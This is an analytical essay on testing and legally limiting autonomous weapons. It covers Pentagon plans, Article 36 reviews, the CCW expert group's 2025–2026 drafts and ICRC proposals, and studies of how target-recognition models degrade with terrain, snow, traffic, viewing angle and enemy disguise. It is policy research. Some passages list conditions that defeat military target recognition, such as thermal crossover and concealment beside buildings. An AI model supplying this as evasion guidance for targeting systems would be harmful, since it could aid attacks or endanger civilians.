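The new command will go further, using combat when possible, as well as realistic exercises, to determine which autonomous systems the Pentagon should expand rapidly, according to Military Times. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command should reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. Its organisers want Congress to pass legislation, but if it doesn't, they expect the defense secretary to delegate whatever authority he already has.

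Combat exposes a model to the enemy's own decoys and the theatre's own traffic, which a test range lacks. But an army fighting for its survival may not check what each munition hit. If it counts every burning vehicle as a success, a model that attacks civilian lorries will look excellent and the army will buy more of it. This mistake is more dangerous because so much money is involved. Inside Government Contracts reports that the 2027 budget request would give the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group about $54 billion, up from roughly $226 million. Exercises are a better place to start because the organisers know what every vehicle is and can add civilian lorries without endangering their drivers.

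### Who gains and who bears the risk

The calculation counts every death equally. Critics object that early use benefits soldiers but puts other people at risk from faults. The lorry drivers may live in territory the army is attacking, and they have no say in whether it tests its weapons in snow. An army that makes both estimates also has a reason to overestimate the lives saved by early use and overlook the deaths caused by faults.

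Advocates can reply that waiting also imposes risks on people without their consent. The munition might protect the residents of a town under bombardment, or conscripts who never chose to fight. The drivers may be worse off if the army uses artillery instead. This reply is strong when an army is defending its own country, because many of the people who bear the weapon's risks also benefit from it. It is much weaker when the army is fighting abroad, unless the munition would replace something less accurate.

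One possible compromise is to give wrongful deaths more weight. If each counted double, the highest acceptable chance of a fault in the example would fall from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. Interim approval would still be acceptable if the estimated chance were 10 per cent, but not if it were slightly higher. Arithmetic cannot determine the right weight, and an army that chooses its own may choose a low one.

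Hurried work can also endanger the soldiers it is supposed to help. CBS News' *Pentagon rush to counter drone threat may be undermining safety standards* reports that an Army explosives-safety specialist warned in a March memo that the Pentagon was in such a rush over drones that "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored". He was writing about an accident in which a small explosive device attached to a drone went off inside a building and injured a Special Forces soldier. A spokeswoman for the Army's special operations command said his comments appeared to be opinion and not based in fact. One accident cannot settle that dispute, and this one did not involve a targeting model.

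Americans near a counter-drone weapon in the United States have some protection from an outside agency. Under an agreement between five federal departments, announced on 9 November 2026, the FAA will quickly assess the safety risks of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it wants more protection, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). Airforce Technology's *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* reports that the departments will also consider aviation requirements and test data while they develop the weapons, and will cooperate on field tests. No such agency acts for the lorry drivers when the army decides whether its summer tests are good enough for snow.

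## The case for limits fixed by law

Advocates of legal limits are concerned first with people like the lorry drivers, who bear the risk but have no say when an army writes its own rules on retesting. The army can also rewrite those rules, waive them or interpret them generously. The advocates argue that no test result can settle whether an army may let a machine choose targets on a road full of civilians, though they do not object to better tests. They want states to decide by treaty where such weapons may operate, for how long, against what, and how close to civilians.

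Much of this view rests on distrust of internal policy, which Human Rights Watch justified in its review of the 2023 directive. The directive prohibits no autonomous weapon outright. It binds the Pentagon but not the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. In the 2012 text, the stated aim was to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimise failures, whereas the 2023 text requires only "sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch also cited a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet required the senior review.

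The review also criticised a small edit to the definition of an unintended engagement. In 2012 the term covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to target. Since 2023 it has covered only force used "against" them. If the munition correctly hits a tank and the blast kills the driver of a lorry behind it, the new wording seems to exclude that death, so testers could record the attack as a success. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the edit was meant to broaden the term. Either way, the department changed what its tests must prevent without consulting anyone outside it.

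Human Rights Watch wants states to ban weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control", ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate the rest so that humans keep such control. Limits on place and time are one way to keep it, because a commander who releases a munition over one stretch of road for ten minutes can find out what is there, which isn't possible for a whole province over a day.

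### Article 36 and the American practice

The international rule closest to a retesting duty is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and need not publish the result.

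The protocol binds only the states that have joined it. Most have, including Britain, France and Russia, but the United States, Israel and Turkey have not. In September 2026 Turkey told a United Nations meeting that each state should conduct legal reviews in line with its own obligations, according to a UN transcript. It also declined to accept that the rules under discussion were settled customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have signed.

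The United States reviews weapons under Pentagon policy, which, unlike Article 36, expressly covers modifications. But the review questions in the 2023 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* are general. Reviewers ask whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that the law specifically prohibits. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate only if nobody could use it lawfully. A munition that can distinguish tanks from lorries in summer is therefore not inherently indiscriminate, even if it performs badly in snow.

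### When a changed weapon is a new one

Article 36 does not define "new". The *Rolling text* (2025) contains the most detailed recent attempt to say when a changed autonomous weapon needs another review. It comes from the GGE on LAWS, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Under the December 2025 draft, states should review any modification with "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

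Under this wording, as under the FDA's rule for medical devices, the need for a review depends on the effect of a change. The munition's new camera or retraining of the model would need a review if it altered the model's errors. However, the draft does not specify a baseline, so a state could compare each update only with the previous one and avoid a review for years.

Lawyers also cannot tell whether a change has a significant impact until somebody has measured its effects. Engineers therefore have to test the change before anyone can decide whether a legal review is necessary, and a state that skips the test may never discover that the law required a review.

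States and campaigners disagree about how large a change must be to require a new review. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to delete "significant" because it could permit overly lenient interpretations. But without any qualifier, every monthly update would need legal review, and lawyers might soon treat the review as a formality. Peru stressed reviews of substantive modifications, according to another United Nations transcript. In September 2026 the chairman of the Group of Governmental Experts replaced words such as "substantially" with "material" throughout the draft, saying the old term was unhelpfully ambiguous (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The new word does not seem any clearer.

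It is harder to say whether the law requires a new review when an unaltered weapon moves to a new theatre, because Article 36 can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, it concerns the weapon itself, which the army's lawyers have already reviewed. The commander, who must take precautions before every attack, then has to consider how the weapon will perform on a particular road. On a wider reading, a review that covered summer farmland is valid only for those circumstances. The word "method" may also support the wider reading, since using an old weapon to hunt vehicles on busy civilian roads without an operator is arguably a new method.

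Mexico's position fits the wider reading better. According to a United Nations transcript, Mexico told the expert group that legal reviews are necessary to identify in advance the conditions for lawful use. If the munition's reviewers recorded such conditions, it would be clear that snow and heavy traffic fell outside them, but if they recorded only that the weapon was lawful, nobody would have an obvious reason to review it again.

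### What the Red Cross would limit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect war victims and promote the laws of war, would rely much less on reviews. In May 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people. It recommended restricting all others through a combination of:

- limits on targets, such as allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature
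- limits on duration, geographical area and scale
- limits on the situation, such as allowing use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- requirements for people to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time.

The ICRC had worked out many of these ideas with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in their 2020 report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. That report divides the means of human control into limits on how a weapon is used, control over its environment, and interaction between people and the machine. To control the environment, the army uses measures such as barriers, warnings and exclusion zones to keep lorries away from the munition, whereas the usual approach is to show through testing that the munition can cope with them.

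The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people and for their other targets to be limited to objects that are military by nature. By August 2026 a draft of the expert group's report contained neither limit. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, and WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) quoted an ICRC legal adviser who doubted that machines could understand the signals that distinguish these people.

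The ICRC's argument about objects is more relevant to retesting. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature, so they are unlikely to become civilian after an attack is planned but before the strike. But a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. The bus looks the same, so no camera could reveal the change. A rule that excluded buses and ordinary trucks would remove this kind of concept shift from the model's task. It would also give the enemy a reason to move ammunition in ordinary trucks, which autonomous weapons could not lawfully attack.

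The rule would not reduce the risk of misidentification. The hypothetical munition is already designed to attack only armoured vehicles, so any lorry it hits in the snow is hit by mistake. The limit on the ICRC's list that would help with this risk is the one restricting use to situations where civilians are not present.

### What the states agreed in Geneva

The December 2025 draft recommended that states set several coarse limits on weapons, restricting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks they can make on their own, and confining them to a defined perimeter and to military objects. It also recommended testing the weapons, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". Stop Killer Robots cautioned against basing tests on simulation.

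A later draft, circulated in July 2026, was more demanding. According to the ICRC, it called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for identification functions that were adequately predictable and reliable. An army that had tested only in summer would have struggled to claim that it met those requirements in winter.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United States and Russia were among the states that insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The adopted version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, or to design and development, but it keeps the principle that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment.

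The following week, the chairman presented the report to diplomats and described measures for various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that its anticipated effects "in different circumstances can be understood". The United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not show him mentioning testing in the intended environment. He had explained earlier that the draft required only that people *can* understand these matters, because it is difficult to ensure that they do. Even if a testing clause survived, it would not bind anyone, because the group agreed on the text without deciding whether it would become law.

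Like the definition in the Pentagon's directive, the group's description covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a class. One part of the group's report may reach further than the directive. Before the report's adoption, the chairman recorded the understanding that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from the senior review only if it has no mode designed to work autonomously. If the army added an operator to the munition but left its autonomous mode in place, the munition would still need the review and would fall within the group's description. The two texts could differ over a weapon that can attack on its own though nobody designed it to.

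The CCW's members then began their five-yearly review conference on 16 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol with binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). WGCU reported that the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. The convention works by consensus, so any member could block a proposal.

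The members agreed on 21 November to spend two years developing an instrument. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before.

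The conference therefore set a timetable for more work. Neither its decision nor the September report requires states to test a weapon in the environment where they will use it, or to use it only in conditions where they have tested it.

### Can a treaty describe what testers cannot?

One objection to legal limits is that if engineers cannot specify the conditions in which a targeting model works, diplomats from 128 countries are unlikely to do better. A treaty also takes years to agree and is hard to amend, while an enemy can change its decoys in a week.

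Supporters of legal limits reply that broad limits require less knowledge of the model than detailed ones. Lawmakers can prohibit use wherever civilians are present without knowing anything about the model, but to permit use "in up to 10 centimetres of snow" they need to know how its errors grow with snow depth.

An invented example shows to what extent this reply is right. Suppose 12 civilian lorries an hour cross the area the munition is searching, and no armoured vehicles appear. The table gives the chance that the munition attacks a lorry if the model mistakes 5 per cent of lorries for armour, and if snow has raised that rate to 40 per cent. It assumes that the model's errors on different lorries are independent.

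| Limit on use | Lorries encountered | Chance of attacking one at a 5% error rate | At a 40% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour flight | 24 | 71% | Almost 100% |
| Ten-minute flight | 2 | 10% | 64% |
| No civilian traffic in the area | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If n is the number of lorries and f is the error rate, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The rule against civilian traffic makes n zero, so f no longer matters. The time limit lowers the chance at either error rate, but the army cannot tell whether ten minutes is short enough until it has measured f by testing in snow.

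The exclusion of civilians requires a different kind of knowledge. The army must know the road is empty, which reconnaissance can sometimes establish, though one lorry that it overlooks faces the full 5 or 40 per cent risk. (Whether an army would respect or could enforce such a rule in war is a separate question.)

States have agreed on limits like this before. The CCW's Protocol III prohibits using air-delivered incendiary weapons to attack a military objective within a "concentration of civilians". Its drafters did not have to calculate how fire spreads through each kind of building. But the phrase covers places such as inhabited towns and columns of refugees, and it might not cover a few lorries on a country road. A treaty that borrowed the phrase could leave the drivers in the invented example unprotected.

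The expert group also accepted the general idea in its 2023 report, which concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The dispute is over fixing particular limits and making them binding.

### Why some states think existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. It added that such weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Turkey opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

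Campaigners sometimes underestimate this argument. The law already requires an army to distinguish civilian objects from military ones, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take precautions in attack. It also prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A commander who sends the munition over a snowy road full of lorries, relying only on summer test results, may well break these rules. If so, a new treaty would prohibit what is already illegal. A rigid limit might also prohibit a well-tested weapon that would have killed fewer people than artillery.

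But existing law leaves the most important judgments to the state that wants to use the weapon. It does not specify how much testing a commander needs before he can anticipate an attack's effects. Lawyers usually examine his decision afterwards, when people have been killed and the munition has destroyed itself. They must also judge it by what he knew at the time, so an army that never tested in snow may be in a better legal position than one that tested and ignored a poor result. A fixed limit, such as a ban on using the weapon where civilians are present, removes that advantage. An outsider would still have to find out whether civilians were on the road, but would not have to reconstruct the model's error rate or what the commander believed about it.

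Britain had considered existing law sufficient but joined the November consensus. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, the experts will consider how existing law applies, what measures would implement it, and whether states need to codify or develop it. States could adopt a duty to test in the intended environment as one of those measures, even if they reject new prohibitions.

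### An empty road in the snow

The ICRC's limits, applied strictly, would bar the army from using the invented munition autonomously on roads that civilian lorries share, even if it passed a snow test. The army could instead close a road and confirm that it was empty, or keep an operator in charge of every attack. However, a rule based on what the weapon can do might require the army to disable the autonomous mode.

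Limits on civilian presence cannot replace retesting. They would let the army release the munition over an empty, snow-covered valley without testing it in snow, unless the treaty also prohibited unpredictable weapons or required tests. No civilian would be at risk there, but the munition might attack the army's own vehicles, or attack decoys instead of real tanks.

The army would also give up some attacks that tests might have shown to be safe. If its only alternative is unguided artillery, more drivers could die on that road than if the treaty had allowed the munition. Advocates can answer that the law does not require the army to fire the artillery, and that a limit should be judged over many wars, including those in which nobody tests honestly. That answer is persuasive if armies often misjudge how well a model works in new conditions, but much less so if they usually judge this correctly.

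## Which changes of environment degrade target recognition, and by how much

Whether a weapon needs new tests, or legal limits in their place, depends on how much worse its targeting model performs when conditions change. A compulsory retest wastes weeks if moving from farmland to snow lowers the model's accuracy by only a point or two. But if such a move usually ruins target recognition, an army that skips the test does not know what its weapon will attack.

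A change of environment is a good trigger for testing if it often causes a large loss of accuracy and people can anticipate the change. A new test is most valuable when a loss is likely but nobody can predict its size. If snow always lowered accuracy by 20 points, for example, engineers could subtract 20 points from the summer result and skip the test flights.

Armed forces seldom publish their own measurements of target recognition. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Maven, the Pentagon's best-known targeting project, has a secret budget and has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. Much of the published research therefore uses civilian vehicles in place of tanks. The best-controlled experiments use radar.

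### Terrain

A model can learn to recognise the ground around a vehicle instead of the vehicle. This is a long-standing problem with MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that two American military research bodies released in the 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a picture. Modern models correctly identify about 99 per cent of the vehicles in MSTAR's standard test.

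Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a model on MSTAR images after blanking out the large central square that contained the vehicle. The model still classified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time from the remaining strip of ground, 16 pixels wide, around the edge, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Other researchers had warned in 2004 and 2005 that the training and test images shared the same ground, so a model could score well without using the vehicle itself.

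*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer collection of radar images, taken from a drone, of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place. A model called SARATR-X identified 96.4 per cent of the test vehicles when the images were split at random into training and test sets, but 19.5 per cent when it was trained only on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested on images from a city, a factory and woodland. The best of the ten models compared identified 33.6 per cent in the second test.

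The second training set had about 20,000 images instead of 68,000, but this probably explains little of the fall. In another test, the team trained the same model on only 18,000 images of 50 vehicle types, and it still identified 85.2 per cent because the test conditions were like those in training.

Shaya made a cleaner comparison with the same collection by training separate models on three versions of the images from the two open scenes: the whole image, only the ground, and only a square around the vehicle. Shaya then tested each model on new images from those scenes and on images from the other three scenes, using the same version the model was trained on. Guessing would be correct 2.5 per cent of the time.

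| What the model could see | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding most of the ground raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, so the ground had caused some of the errors made by the models that saw whole images. The models that saw only the square still got more than two-thirds of the vehicles wrong, which suggests other causes as well, such as buildings and trees, which block some of a vehicle's echoes and add their own. But the square was 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle's box was 45, so about two-thirds of the square was still ground, and the experiment may understate how much the ground contributed.

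These figures probably overstate how much target recognition would degrade in the invented munition. Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a lorry, and confusing two makes of van would not cause an attack.

Accounts of Project Maven, which began in 2017 with software that found objects in drone video and later added satellite images, describe a similar fall in military use. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book *Project Maven* (2026) by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too, so the change of background may not account for the whole loss. Neither account defines success or gives the number of test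 images.

Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) also found that vehicle detectors trained on ordinary aerial photographs from one region did not work well in others (*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*). Using artificial images to train the detectors for the new region raised a standard detection score by 4 to 23 per cent compared with training on the original region alone. The move had probably lowered the original detectors' scores by at least a similar amount, although some of the gain could have come from having more training images.

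Engineers could have predicted that the radar models were vulnerable. A model that can identify a vehicle hidden from it is using something other than the vehicle, and Shaya's check for this takes only two extra training runs. The size of the loss is harder to predict. In Shaya's experiments, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt scored within a point of each other on familiar ground, but ConvNeXt did better by 6 points in new scenes. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite order, with SARATR-X ahead by 3 points. An army could not have told from the models' ordinary test scores which would perform better on new terrain.

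### Season and weather

Snow covers part of a vehicle and most of the ground around it, changing the appearance of both. In the best-known measurement, soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, but Maven's figure fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by the Kyiv Independent.

A fall by half would clearly justify a new test, but the figures include no result for soldiers in snow, so it is unclear how much harder the images had become for anyone. The sample size and the type of images are also unknown.

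Manson's account of the first weeks of the war in Ukraine in 2022 gives an even lower range, with detection scores of 10 to 30 per cent. Snow was one reason, but the models, trained on data from deserts and the Philippines, also had trouble recognising tanks at all, let alone tanks that had lost their turrets. The Americans collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had companies retrain the models. Developers did some of this retraining overnight, according to the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

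Kraus reports that developers repaired the failing models and that by May the American unit using Maven was frequently passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine. Advocates of fast deployment could reasonably cite this as a success. But while the models were failing, their output went through people before it reached any weapon. An autonomous munition with the same fault would have attacked whatever it misidentified as a target. The recovery is also weak evidence about performance in snow, because the snow had melted by May.

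*WiSE-OD* (2025) tested detectors on thermal camera images with simulated snow and other kinds of damage added. With snow, one detector's score fell from about 78 out of 100 to about 8, and another version's fell from about 77 to 15. Random noise reduced the first detector's score to 28. These results show that the detectors were fragile, but simulated snow is a poor substitute for real thermal images of a cold vehicle on frozen ground.

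Thermal cameras have a more predictable weakness called thermal crossover, which often happens around dawn and dusk. An object and its background reach about the same temperature, and the contrast between them disappears. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) found that detectors missed more drones in these conditions, as well as against cluttered urban backgrounds. A munition tested only at midday could have the same trouble in the evening, even within its approved area and season.

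Radar avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need light or warmth. But a model trained on radar images of dry ground may not recognise vehicles in wet snow. Liu and colleagues collected their images without rain or snow, mostly at night and in light winds, so their results don't show whether it would.

Winter's arrival is easy to predict, and some loss of accuracy in Ukraine was also predictable from where the models had been trained. People learned how large the loss was only when they used the models there.

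### Population

Heavier civilian traffic gives a model more chances to be wrong. The clearest military example is Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its software classified radar tracks, not pictures of vehicles, but it too was used on a very different mix of objects from the one its designers expected.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which independently advises the Secretary of Defense, investigated how Patriot performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The coalition had deployed about 60 Patriot fire units to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

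Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and no missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery he mistook for an enemy missile site.

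During 30 days of fighting, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board estimated that, with so many aircraft and Patriot radars, units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. An error rate of one in a million would have been enough to produce two shootdowns. Even so, friendly fire made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft among 11 targets. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable.

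The number of friendly aircraft is the change of base rate in this case. The board identified three other problems that would have been dangerous even in a less crowded sky:

- Mode IV, the coded radio exchange that aircraft used to identify themselves as friendly, performed very poorly. It had also done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.
- Patriot units received too little information from other radars, such as those on surveillance aircraft and warships. Some had only a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters.
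- The system worked largely automatically, and crews had learned to trust it. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, which would leave little time for human decisions, but not for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

Training made the last problem worse. According to an Army briefing reported in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied".

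The failure of Mode IV made units more likely to misidentify any given aircraft, and the automatic operation and poor connections reduced the chance that someone would correct the mistake. The large number of flights created more opportunities for an uncorrected misidentification. It is impossible to say how much each factor contributed, because the board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, and its full report is secret.

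A new test before the invasion might not have prevented the deaths. A trial with a few hundred friendly flights would probably have missed an error that occurs once in a million observations. Exercises had already revealed the fault in Mode IV, so another test would have helped only if someone had acted on the result. But planners could have predicted almost exactly how the mix of aircraft would change, because the aircraft were their own. An army that sends a munition to look for tanks on foreign roads knows much less about the traffic there.

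*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven entered use in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it examined. At that rate, an area of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections, however many tanks were there. Analysts can discard them, though this takes time. A munition acting alone would need a much lower rate, and a rate measured in empty fields would not apply to a town.

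### Sensor and viewing angle

In radar experiments by Liu and colleagues, changing the direction from which the sensor viewed the target affected recognition accuracy far more than changing the sensor hardware. The table shows the accuracy of SARATR-X when one condition differed between training and testing.

| Difference between training and test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
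| Polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6% |
| Steeper view of the vehicle | 39.9% |
| View from other sides of the vehicle | 26.4% |

The comparison is rough because the model had 68,000 training images in the first row and between about 19,000 and 28,000 in the last four. The ranking still makes physical sense, because radar echoes come mostly from a vehicle's corners and flat surfaces, and a change of viewpoint exposes different ones to the radar.

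Radar researchers have treated viewing angle as a separate problem since the 1990s. MSTAR's standard operating condition uses training images taken 17 degrees below the horizontal and test images taken at 15 degrees, which is nearly the same view. The familiar figure of 99 per cent accuracy comes from this condition. The extended operating conditions are harder, and those in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) include views at 30 and 45 degrees, different versions of the same vehicle, and added noise.

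Shaya measured the effect of angle more carefully by giving every model the same number of training images. Models trained at a single angle and tested at that same angle identified 83 to 89 per cent of vehicles. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees, and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

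This loss is the most regular in any of these experiments, but accuracy still varied widely around the averages. At a gap of 15 degrees, it ranged from 37 to 73 per cent depending on which angles were involved. The models coped fairly well with the step between 30 and 45 degrees but had difficulty with the step from 45 to 60. An engineer could use the average to decide when to test, but would still need to run the test.

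Good overall accuracy can also conceal the effect of gaps in the training images. Shaya trained models on images of 30 vehicle types at both a shallow angle and one 45 degrees steeper, and of 10 other types at the shallow angle only. At the steep angle, the models identified 69 per cent of vehicles from the first group but only 9 per cent from the second. When none of the 40 types had steep training images, accuracy was 22 per cent. The models trained with steep images of 30 types assigned almost 90 per cent of the steep images of the other 10 to types in the first group. Shaya calls these identifications confident, but the published tables report only labels, not the models' scores.

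The remedy is simple because a weapon's viewing angle is usually known. Shaya suggests sending an image to a human analyst if its viewing angle is too far from the nearest training angle for any likely vehicle. An autonomous munition would have to break off its attack instead. That could happen often, since a munition that searches from a shallow angle and then dives steeply images its target from many angles within seconds.

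There is less evidence about replacing one camera with another. Lenhard and colleagues studied thermal images of drones from several public collections, whose cameras and image processing varied widely and were often undocumented. Even their best detector missed more than 40 per cent of the drones. The choice of training images affected performance more than the size or generation of the detector, so an army could not rely on a newer model to solve the problem. Performance also depended on the direction of transfer between collections, so a detector that still works after a change from camera A to camera B may fail after a change from B to A.

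Maven's developers made a larger change when they adapted software made for satellite images to run on drones. Manson told Bateman that this had partly failed, but she also blamed late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so the episode is weak evidence about the sensors. In a more direct example, she told The Wire China that a drop of sea spray can interfere with tracking on a drone boat with one camera.

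A change of hardware is the easiest change to notice, because someone has to order and install the new part. The resulting loss in recognition performance is harder to predict, since it was only 7 points for a new radar band but could be much larger for a new thermal camera.

### The adversary

An enemy can cause many of these changes deliberately by parking tanks beside factory walls, moving when vehicles and ground are equally warm, or driving among civilian traffic. The terrain results are therefore also some evidence about concealment. The models that Shaya trained on whole images taken on open ground identified only 24 per cent of the vehicles at the factory, even though nobody had disguised them.

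Evidence about deliberate disguise is much weaker. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists camouflage, materials and the arrangement of parts among the things that alter a vehicle's radar echo. Neither Shaya nor Liu and colleagues tested camouflage or decoys. The turretless tanks in Ukraine show that a large change in shape can defeat a model, but battle damage caused that change, and no published figure isolates the effect of the change in shape.

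An earlier test can still be useful after the enemy adapts, depending on how many targets have changed. Suppose the munition's model detects 90 per cent of ordinary tanks, and the enemy disguises one tank in ten. If the model misses every disguised tank, it detects 81 per cent of all tanks. If it finds every one, it detects 91 per cent, so the old result still gives a useful range. But if the enemy disguises nine tanks in ten, the range runs from 9 to 99 per cent, and the old result is almost useless.

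A test without decoys can measure how often the model mistakes a lorry for a tank, but not how often it will attack a realistic wooden tank. An attack on a decoy in an empty field mostly wastes a munition. Civilians are in more danger when an enemy starts using ordinary lorries for military work, because developers may then train the model to treat similar lorries as targets.

An army can predict that its enemy will adapt, but usually not when or how, and it may not notice a successful disguise. A rule that requires testing only after proof of a change therefore works poorly for changes the enemy makes.

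### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the five changes by the strength of the evidence that they damage recognition or its results, not by how dangerous they are. An unexpected decoy could do more harm than a new camera, even though there is less research on decoys.

| Change | Best evidence | Main weakness | Was the loss predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Terrain | 96.8% to 22.8% in new scenes (Shaya) | Civilian vehicles, radar only | A loss, yes; its size, no |
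| 2. Sensor and angle | 83–89% to 57% with a view 15 degrees away (Shaya) | Little evidence on swapping cameras | Fairly well for angle, poorly for hardware |
| 3. Population | 2 of 11 Patriot targets were friendly (Defense Science Board) | One case with several causes | Yes, if the army knows the traffic |
| 4. Season and weather | About 60% to 30% in snow (Kyiv Independent) | Second-hand figures with no published test | A loss, yes; its size, no |
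| 5. Adversary | Turretless tanks in Ukraine (The Wire China) | No measured loss | Only in general terms |

Terrain ranks first because two separate teams measured very large losses in recognition, and accounts of Maven describe a similar collapse in the field. The experiments on viewing angle are equally good, but sensor ranks lower because it also includes hardware changes that may do little harm. Population ranks above season because the Patriot investigators had access to military records, while the figures for snow come secondhand from journalists. Those two could easily switch places if the Pentagon published its results from Ukraine.

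The evidence is strong enough to justify retesting when a weapon moves to clearly different terrain or views its targets from a new angle. Snow probably justifies retesting too, since it changes the background at least as much as many changes of terrain do. A change in traffic may need only a new calculation if testers already know how often the model mistakes lorries for tanks.

### Trials that would settle the question

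Better evidence would require researchers to change one condition at a time. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that researchers cannot systematically separate the causes of failure using existing collections of aerial images. The images in one widely used collection, for example, are concentrated in certain places and periods. If all the winter images come from one country and all the summer images from another, nobody can tell whether the snow or the country caused a model's errors.

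A useful trial would film the same tanks and lorries in all eight combinations of two sites, two cameras, and snow or no snow. Testers would run several models on the images without retraining them, and soldiers would try to identify the vehicles in the same images. If the soldiers also did badly in snow, the models' errors there would be partly due to the images. A separate team could then repeat the trial with decoys and camouflage that the developers had never seen.

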